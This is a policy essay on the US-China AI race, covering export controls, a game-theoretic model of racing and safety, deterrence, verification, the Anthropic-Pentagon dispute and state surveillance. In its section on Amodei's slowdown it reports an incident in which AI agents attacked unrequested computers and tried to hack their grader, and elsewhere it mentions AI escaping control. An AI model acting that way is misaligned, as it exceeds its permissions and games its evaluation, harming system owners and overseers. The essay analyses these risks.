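In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. On 2 December the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to those standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to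 The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The Financial Times reported that the discovery did not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance.

If a Chinese lab had found the weaknesses first, Beijing would probably have learned of them before anyone in the United States, and the operators of American networks might have had no warning. This is the strongest recent evidence for premise 5, that democracies must stay ahead. But being ahead gives only temporary protection. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a short time, so others probably can too, and they now know from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find.

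The lead is also short compared with the time it takes to switch to new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the announcement, by which time a follower four to seven months behind might have caught up. Governments are usually slower, and in 2022 the US government set 2035 as the goal for its own systems. Switching also can't protect messages that a foreign spy agency has already recorded under the old encryption, because the agency can read them once it learns how to break that encryption.

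An American lead in this field could also let the United States read other countries' messages before those countries change their encryption. Whether this is defensive depends on whose messages it reads.

### Why surveillance is different

A censor can still use last year's AI model to read this year's messages, but a hacker using the same model may find that defenders have already fixed every flaw it can detect. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

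Even a 24-month American lead would deny the Chinese police little that they use today. In December 2026, they would still have models about as good as the best of December 2024. Hangzhou was already connecting DeepSeek to City Brain, its urban management system, in February 2025. A lead in chips could still delay any effort to study every citizen closely, but nobody has shown that China is attempting this.

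### Whether controls hold China back

The best evidence that export controls work is what Chinese companies say about them. According to Anthropic, executives at China's top labs say the chip shortage is a main constraint and blame the controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Executives who want to buy chips have a reason to say this, but Chinese companies have long smuggled and rented them, which suggests the executives mean it.

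Critics reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they couldn't otherwise win. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. Every buyer who switches to Huawei helps it fund its next chip and find faults in its software. A shortage of chips may also push Chinese labs to find more efficient algorithms, and Kaplan's account of recent progress makes this concern more serious.

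Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls. China still can't buy the most advanced chip-making machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. The early spending is a good answer to the claim that the controls created China's ambition, but a weaker answer to the claim that they created demand for Chinese chips, because Chinese companies mostly preferred Nvidia before the controls, whatever their government wanted.

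Both sides could be right about different years. Suppose the controls cut China's computing power to a third of what it would have been, but raise its growth from 2-fold to 2.4-fold a year. China would then have less computing power than without the controls for about six years (ln 3 / ln 1.2), and more after that. If growth rises to 3-fold, that period shrinks to less than three years. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real effect on growth. Someone who expects powerful AI by 2028 should want the controls under either assumption, while someone who expects it in the late 2030s might not.

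The November rule on remote access should provide some evidence. If Chinese models fall further behind during 2027, supporters will credit the rule, but its effect will be hard to separate from that of American labs making distillation harder. Huawei's sales to companies that used to rent computing power abroad would be a more direct sign of whether the rule is also building up the industry it was meant to hold back.

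## What a race does to safety, and the alternatives to racing

Washington may see chip controls, drone programmes and bigger data centres as purely defensive, but Beijing has to plan for what the United States could do with them. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which a state makes itself safer in a way that makes its rival less safe, and the rival's response can leave both worse off. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition holds for hacking, since people can use the same model to find software flaws to repair or exploit.

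An AI race also has a danger that a race to build tanks lacks. A competitor can save time by skipping safety work on its own system, and an AI that escaped its developers' control could harm every country, including the one that built it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

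Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can let it win. This is worth s(1 − e) to the follower, because the leader's AI works with probability s. Or the follower can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. Overtaking pays if

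s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

s = Δ/e

or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. If it is any more careful than that, the follower gains by being reckless.

With a gap of 0.25 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5 and the gap stays the same, the safety level doubles to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. If enmity is 0.25 or lower, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

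So a leader becomes safer if its lead grows or if enmity falls, but a policy that extends the lead may also raise enmity. Suppose export controls widen the lead from 0.25 to 0.35 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then drops from 0.5 to 0.44.

In the model, more information can also make disaster more likely. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when neither team knows any capability, even its own, and 67 percent when both teams know both capabilities. The risk rises because teams that know they are almost level abandon nearly all their precautions. Public benchmarks give real AI companies this knowledge. But the teams in the model have no agreement with each other. If they had one, they would need information to check that everyone was keeping it.

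### What a two-year lead could buy

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei argued that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend part of that lead on safety. The formula supports his logic. If full precautions would take two years of extra work, a two-year lead is a gap of 1 and a six-month lead is a gap of 0.25. If they would take five years, the same leads are gaps of only 0.4 and 0.1.

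| Lead | Chance of disaster if full safety takes 2 years (enmity 1 / 0.5) | Chance of disaster if full safety takes 5 years (enmity 1 / 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 83% / 67% | 93% / 87% |
| 6 months | 75% / 50% | 90% / 80% |
| 2 years | 0% / 0% | 60% / 20% |

These percentages show how much Amodei's argument depends on the length of the lead, but they are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster. His argument requires a lead at least three times as long as the measured American lead of about four to seven months. It also requires the safety work to be fairly quick. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

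A more basic difficulty is that the gap in the formula is between the leader and the second-best team, wherever that team is. Anthropic's closest rivals are American. OpenAI, for example, found weaknesses in widely used cryptography at about the same time as Anthropic did. A long lead over China gives an American company little room to slow down if another American company would overtake it.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. For example, in their model every team is equally hostile to every other, and all teams choose their safety levels simultaneously instead of reacting to each other over time. A commenter on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page adds that the model has no government regulator, and that developers have some incentive to build safe systems, because unsafe ones may not work well in the real world.

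Amodei goes further and argues that companies can compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This may well work for practices that take little time or money, but the model is about more demanding ones, where a company that copies its careful rival falls behind.

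### Critics of the race

Tegmark's main objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion* is that nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than people, so a coalition of democracies that built one first would lose control of it like anyone else. He would prefer that Washington and Beijing each impose binding safety standards on their own companies. He argues that this doesn't require the two governments to trust each other, because neither wants its own companies to build something that could overthrow it.

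Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of those who want to race but conclude that states should not. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. They expect a race to increase the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate.

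Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Restraint is therefore better if p is more than one half. But if racing alone were worth 5, racing would be worth 4p + 1, which is more than restraint is worth for any value of p.

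The disagreement is therefore about whether winning alone is better than nobody winning, which depends on how likely the winner is to lose control. Suppose a superintelligence that obeys its owner is worth twice as much to that owner as mutual restraint, and one that escapes is worth nothing. Winning alone is better than mutual restraint if the chance of losing control is below 50 percent. Amodei believes developers can make the risk "very small" with the right choices, so he has good reason to want to win. Tegmark doesn't believe this, so he would prefer mutual restraint even if victory were certain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues from a mathematical model that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

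### What China is racing for

These arguments all assume that two states want the same thing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, questions this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could help create one.

China's published plans mostly fit his view. Its 2017 strategy set the ambitious goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is about using AI throughout the economy. Some Chinese companies have different aims. DeepSeek's founder has said he wants to build AI as capable as people, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as his company's goal. Chinese labs probably put an unusually large share of their chips into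 their best models. A government racing for superintelligence would want this, but companies trying to attract customers would want it too.

Beijing also seems to take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

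The party would be unlikely to print such a warning in that journal if its leaders objected to it, so the essay is good evidence that Chinese officials can openly argue for caution. It is much weaker evidence that China would slow down, because American company leaders have published similar warnings for years while building the technology as fast as they could. A government that fears an intelligence explosion might even decide that it should control the first one. China's spending would be better evidence of its plans than essays are. For example, if China built one giant training cluster under state control, Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument would be much harder to defend.

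### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose preventing a race through deterrence, without any agreement between states. No state would make a bid for AI dominance, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might start with spying, then corrupt the training run through covert cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

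The proposal suits states that distrust inspectors, because each relies on its own spies. But the threat has to be likely enough to succeed. Let b be the chance that rivals notice a project in time and stop it, G what the state gains if the project succeeds, and C what it loses if they stop it. The threat deters the state if

b > G / (G + C)

If the gain G and the loss C are equal, b has to be more than one half. Rivals with an 80 percent chance of noticing the project and a 60 percent chance of stopping it once they noticed would fall just short, at 48 percent. If G were nine times C, b would have to exceed 90 percent. This is a serious problem for the proposal, which is meant for a technology that brings decisive power and so makes G enormous. Rivals could raise C by threatening war, but a threat to start a war with a nuclear power over a data centre may not be believed.

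Rivals also need to know when to act. A nuclear test is easy to detect, but a lab approaches superintelligence gradually, by running more experiments on computers it already has. Better algorithms make detection harder still, because they let a lab use a smaller cluster, which is easier to hide. If a state overreacts to a false alarm, it may bomb a harmless project and start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has written about the changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

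Physical attacks on data centres are possible, as Iran's strikes in the Gulf showed, but those came during a war. An attack in peacetime would be a much bigger step. A workable policy of threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects would need clear public limits on what a rival may build, data centres far from cities, and a way to stop a project by cyberattack without killing anyone.

### Amodei's slowdown

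In September 2026, Amodei himself called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minor, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure for its own attacks. He wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

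His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators about as much access as employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

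The second step addresses the rival in the same city, and it doesn't depend on China. The November essay adds an outline for legislation that includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve future models. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version and postpone a large training run.

Lifland's group estimated how much time these measures would buy:

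| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period for every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day waiting period throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |

The six-week pause causes so little delay because research continues during it, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. All these estimates come from a model of AI progress with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, the United States could adopt the longer waiting period without losing its lead, but a lead of four months would shrink by a good part.

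Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that a slowdown would help China. Amodei replies that the slowdown should be combined with tighter export controls, so that China slows down as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But he considers Anthropic's standards far too low, and points out that the company is racing to superintelligence in order to lead its race to the top.

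Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, where Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but also wants America to have an overwhelming lead in it. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. The two positions are compatible if the lead allows time for safety work, as in the race model, but not if the United States uses it to stay as far ahead as possible.

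Combining the plan with export controls made it unacceptable in Beijing. China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof" that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", as reported in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). The Chinese policy commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

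Others in China questioned the company's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D* (2026) noted that an earlier call for a slowdown, in June, came days after Anthropic reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. State media have an interest in casting doubt on an American company's warnings, but Xiang objects to the terms of the offer. A state that agreed to slow down while its rival cut off its supply of chips would be agreeing to stay behind.

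### A negotiated slowdown

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The pause itself would be risky, since a lead of a few months leaves little time for a difficult negotiation.

An agreement would need a limit that each side could check. The usual candidate is compute, because large data centres need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 580 days to perform 10^26 operations, a total that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. But if algorithms become six times as efficient each year, then a year later the same cluster could train an equally good model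 in about 97 days. The agreement would have to tighten the limit every year or also restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to see.

It would also need an accurate count of chips. The servers in the Supermicro smuggling case alone may have contained more than 50,000, so American officials' first estimate of China's total would probably be far off.

The time a cheater needs to train a dangerous model matters as much as the number of chips. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond if it broke the deal. If a secret project could train a dangerous model in three months, inspectors who took six months to find it would be too late.

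Past agreements show how much difference inspections can make. In 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to let each other's inspectors monitor missile sites, and then destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

AI labs are harder to open to foreigners than missile sites. An inspector who counts missiles learns little about how to build them, but one who visits an AI lab might leave with an algorithm worth months of work. China and the United States would each suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Both might accept sealed devices that reported how much computing a cluster had done without revealing what it had computed. They would have to design the devices together and check samples at random, since neither would trust hardware that the other had built alone.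 Nobody has yet publicly shown that such devices could withstand tampering by a determined government.

Such a deal would have drawbacks even if it worked. It would delay medical and scientific benefits, give up the American lead, and hand governments new powers over computing that they could abuse. It would also need terms that did not leave China permanently behind, the condition Salib considers essential.

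### The US-China talks of 2026

The actual talks have covered much smaller steps. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), said that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs but that some experts still considered the steps important. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' sentences about the channel, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text had "AI".

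Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. But ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

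Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This sounds broader than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it commits neither army to much, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from a list is involved in the decision.

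The incident channel is the most useful result so far, partly because it works without inspectors. It does depend on a government admitting to its rival that something has gone wrong, and on someone at the other end answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine tests of the channel would be an easy way to start.

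An alert could help the United States and China even if neither trusts the other's motives. If a swarm of American AI agents accidentally began attacking Chinese computers, the United States would want China to know that it wasn't an act of war. But China would have to believe the message, and a state that had launched a deliberate attack would also have good reason to send it.

### UN rules on autonomous weapons

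On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, the conference left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. One of the main obstacles to binding rules is therefore a democracy with a large lead in AI, which fits poorly with the idea that such a lead would bring better rules for everyone.

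Verification may be even harder for these weapons than for large models. An inspector could look at one of the Azov corps' Hornet drones before a battle without learning whether its crew would let it attack by itself. Countries could require weapons to record each human approval, but a government could fake the records.

A state that refuses inspectors still leaves evidence on the battlefield. Ukraine's military intelligence learned how the Russian V2U drone works by taking captured ones apart. If a rule limited what a weapon's software can do, for example by banning it from recognising people as targets, an enemy or a neutral laboratory could check the wreckage for violations. It would be far harder to tell from wreckage whether an operator had broken a rule about how to use the weapon. But a limit on the software would also ban drones that fire only after a person approves, so the armies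 that use such drones most would probably oppose it.

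## Military and police AI inside democracies

Governments in Geneva have two years to draft limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon already included such a limit, along with a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, and in February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company give up both. The case for a democratic lead assumes that democracies will use powerful AI with more restraint than autocracies would, so a lead protects much less if democracies drop their restraints to keep pace.

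### Two clauses in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked the model, so it had no technical way to enforce these two restrictions.

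The company gave a different reason for each. It thought Claude was too unreliable to be used in combat without human control, and it argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

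Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, had just called Anthropic hostile in an official memo, but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here."

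OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). It agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for all lawful purposes but said the contract protected red lines much like Anthropic's. After criticism, it added a clause against intentionally using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance of other targets that also captures Americans' data. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard, and Google and others reached agreements that spring. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

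A company's refusal prevents a use only if every capable rival also refuses. If five companies each had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing, all five would refuse about 3 percent of the time. Punishing the first company to refuse makes the others less likely to follow. By September the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). It expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

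### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and it won in one and lost in the other.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
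| Ruling | Against the government, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government had justified its actions with a four-page memo in which Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining justification was distrust of the company, which officials based partly on Anthropic's criticism of them in the press. Lin held that they had punished the company for protected speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand and broken the procurement law.

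She also wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked. Her ruling therefore protects a company from retaliation but gives it no right to control what the military does with its product. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that she did not decide whether a company's choices about how its technology is used are protected speech.

The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the label while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war. In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology trade group, explains that under their reading of the 2018 law a supplier can be a risk without any bad intent, because to "manipulate" a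 product means to control it skilfully and to "deny" a function means to refuse it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". But the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the military cannot use an old version for ever. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court also cited built-in restrictions that had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

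The majority's free-speech reasoning relied on timing. In the opinion, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas observes that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025 even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei called for limits on AI weapons in January, and acted only after the company had rejected the clause.

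Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she thought it covered only subversion by deceit, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that what Congress said when it passed the law also supports a narrower meaning. Henderson's argument is stronger because, unlike a saboteur, a supplier that announces its limits before signing lets the army buy elsewhere.

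The two courts' findings about motive conflict less than they seem to, because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin's case included Hegseth's ban on contractors doing non-military business with Anthropic, while the appeals court reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. The timing is good evidence that the Pentagon ended the relationship over a contract term, but it doesn't explain the ban on contractors, since Hegseth could have replaced Claude without it.

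On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The second label stays in force in the meantime.

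### Who should decide what an army may do

The best case for the government is about accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the army but not the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only group to file a brief on the government's side in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

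Company limits also pose a serious practical problem if a commander can't be sure that the software will do the same job next month. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

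Anthropic's best reply is that requiring uses to be "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is older than the technology. The company also knows better than the Pentagon where its model fails. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude in combat, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

Thayer is right that elected officials should set the limits, but Congress, which is also elected, has not decided whether the government may use AI to analyse Americans' data in bulk. Until it does, "all lawful uses" leaves most of the decision to the executive branch, whose lawyers often interpret surveillance law in secret. His argument is also a better reason for dropping a supplier than for trying to ruin it. Still, a contract clause is a poor substitute for a statute, because the company can change its mind. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and withdrew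 the promise in February 2025.

### Watching people in the United States, Britain and the West Bank

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses several surveillance methods usually associated with China in this debate. Its officers can use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph someone in the street and search for the face in government databases. The news site 404 Media, which revealed the app in 2025, reported that the search covered about 200 million images. Even if only one in a billion comparisons with those images gave a false match, about 18 percent of searches for a person who wasn't in the databases would produce a stranger's name.

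In one case 404 Media described, ICE's facial recognition app gave two different names for the same woman. Officers can catch such mistakes only if they look at other evidence. But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had told him that it treats a match as definitive and that an officer may disregard a birth certificate showing that the person is American.

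ICE also links databases. In 2025 it agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport and tracking each case. Another Palantir tool, ELITE, maps possible targets, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. Some of its addresses come from the federal health department. In August 2025 the tax agency gave ICE about 47,000 taxpayers' addresses, many of which people had provided to comply with tax law. A federal judge ruled that November that sharing them was illegal.

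This follows the same sequence as Xinjiang's platform, from a shared identifier to a file, a list and a visit from officers. Unlike in Xinjiang, the person can go to court and reporters can publish the documents. ICE also has far fewer officers than the 200,000 officials who visited families in Xinjiang. That gap depends partly on money, and in 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in extra funds over four years.

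Local police hold another large store of data, from cameras that read number plates. Flock Safety, a private company, runs a network of more than 80,000 of these cameras. In May 2025 an officer in Texas searched the network nationwide for a woman who had given herself an abortion, and local forces elsewhere ran searches on behalf of ICE. Many towns had installed the cameras to catch car thieves. Moscow's authorities similarly extended the use of their cameras to look for men who were contesting conscription.

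Britain uses live facial recognition much as the Moscow metro does. Thirteen police forces operate vans that compare passing faces with a watchlist (Bernard, 2026, *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*). London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and receiving 2,077 alerts. Ten were false, which is about 0.5 percent of alerts and one for every 310,000 faces scanned. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, though ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely.

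The London figures show that searching for known people can be accurate, but accurate software can still do harm, since it also found Moscow's protesters. Protesters in London are protected because the police put criminal suspects on the list rather than government critics, but Parliament has never passed a law that specifically governs the technology.

Israel surveils Palestinians in the West Bank, who have no vote in Israeli elections. Israeli soldiers have used a phone app, Blue Wolf, to photograph Palestinians and look up their files, and commanders once gave prizes to the units that took the most pictures. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that a related system, Red Wolf, scans faces at checkpoints in Hebron, shows soldiers a colour for each person, and adds people to its database without their consent. Israeli settlers in Hebron don't use those checkpoints.

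### How bulk analysis escapes the law

US privacy law mostly controls how the government gets information about a particular person. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, and for many searches the police must first persuade a judge that they have probable cause. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally lose this protection for records they hand to a third party, such as a bank or a phone company.

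The court narrowed that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The court ruled, by five votes to four, that demanding at least seven days of such records is a search, which usually requires a warrant. Government lawyers concluded that the ruling did not apply to records that agencies buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think it needed a warrant for location data that it bought from a broker. Immigration agencies have also bought such data. Much of it comes from ordinary phone apps, and few users read the terms they agree to.

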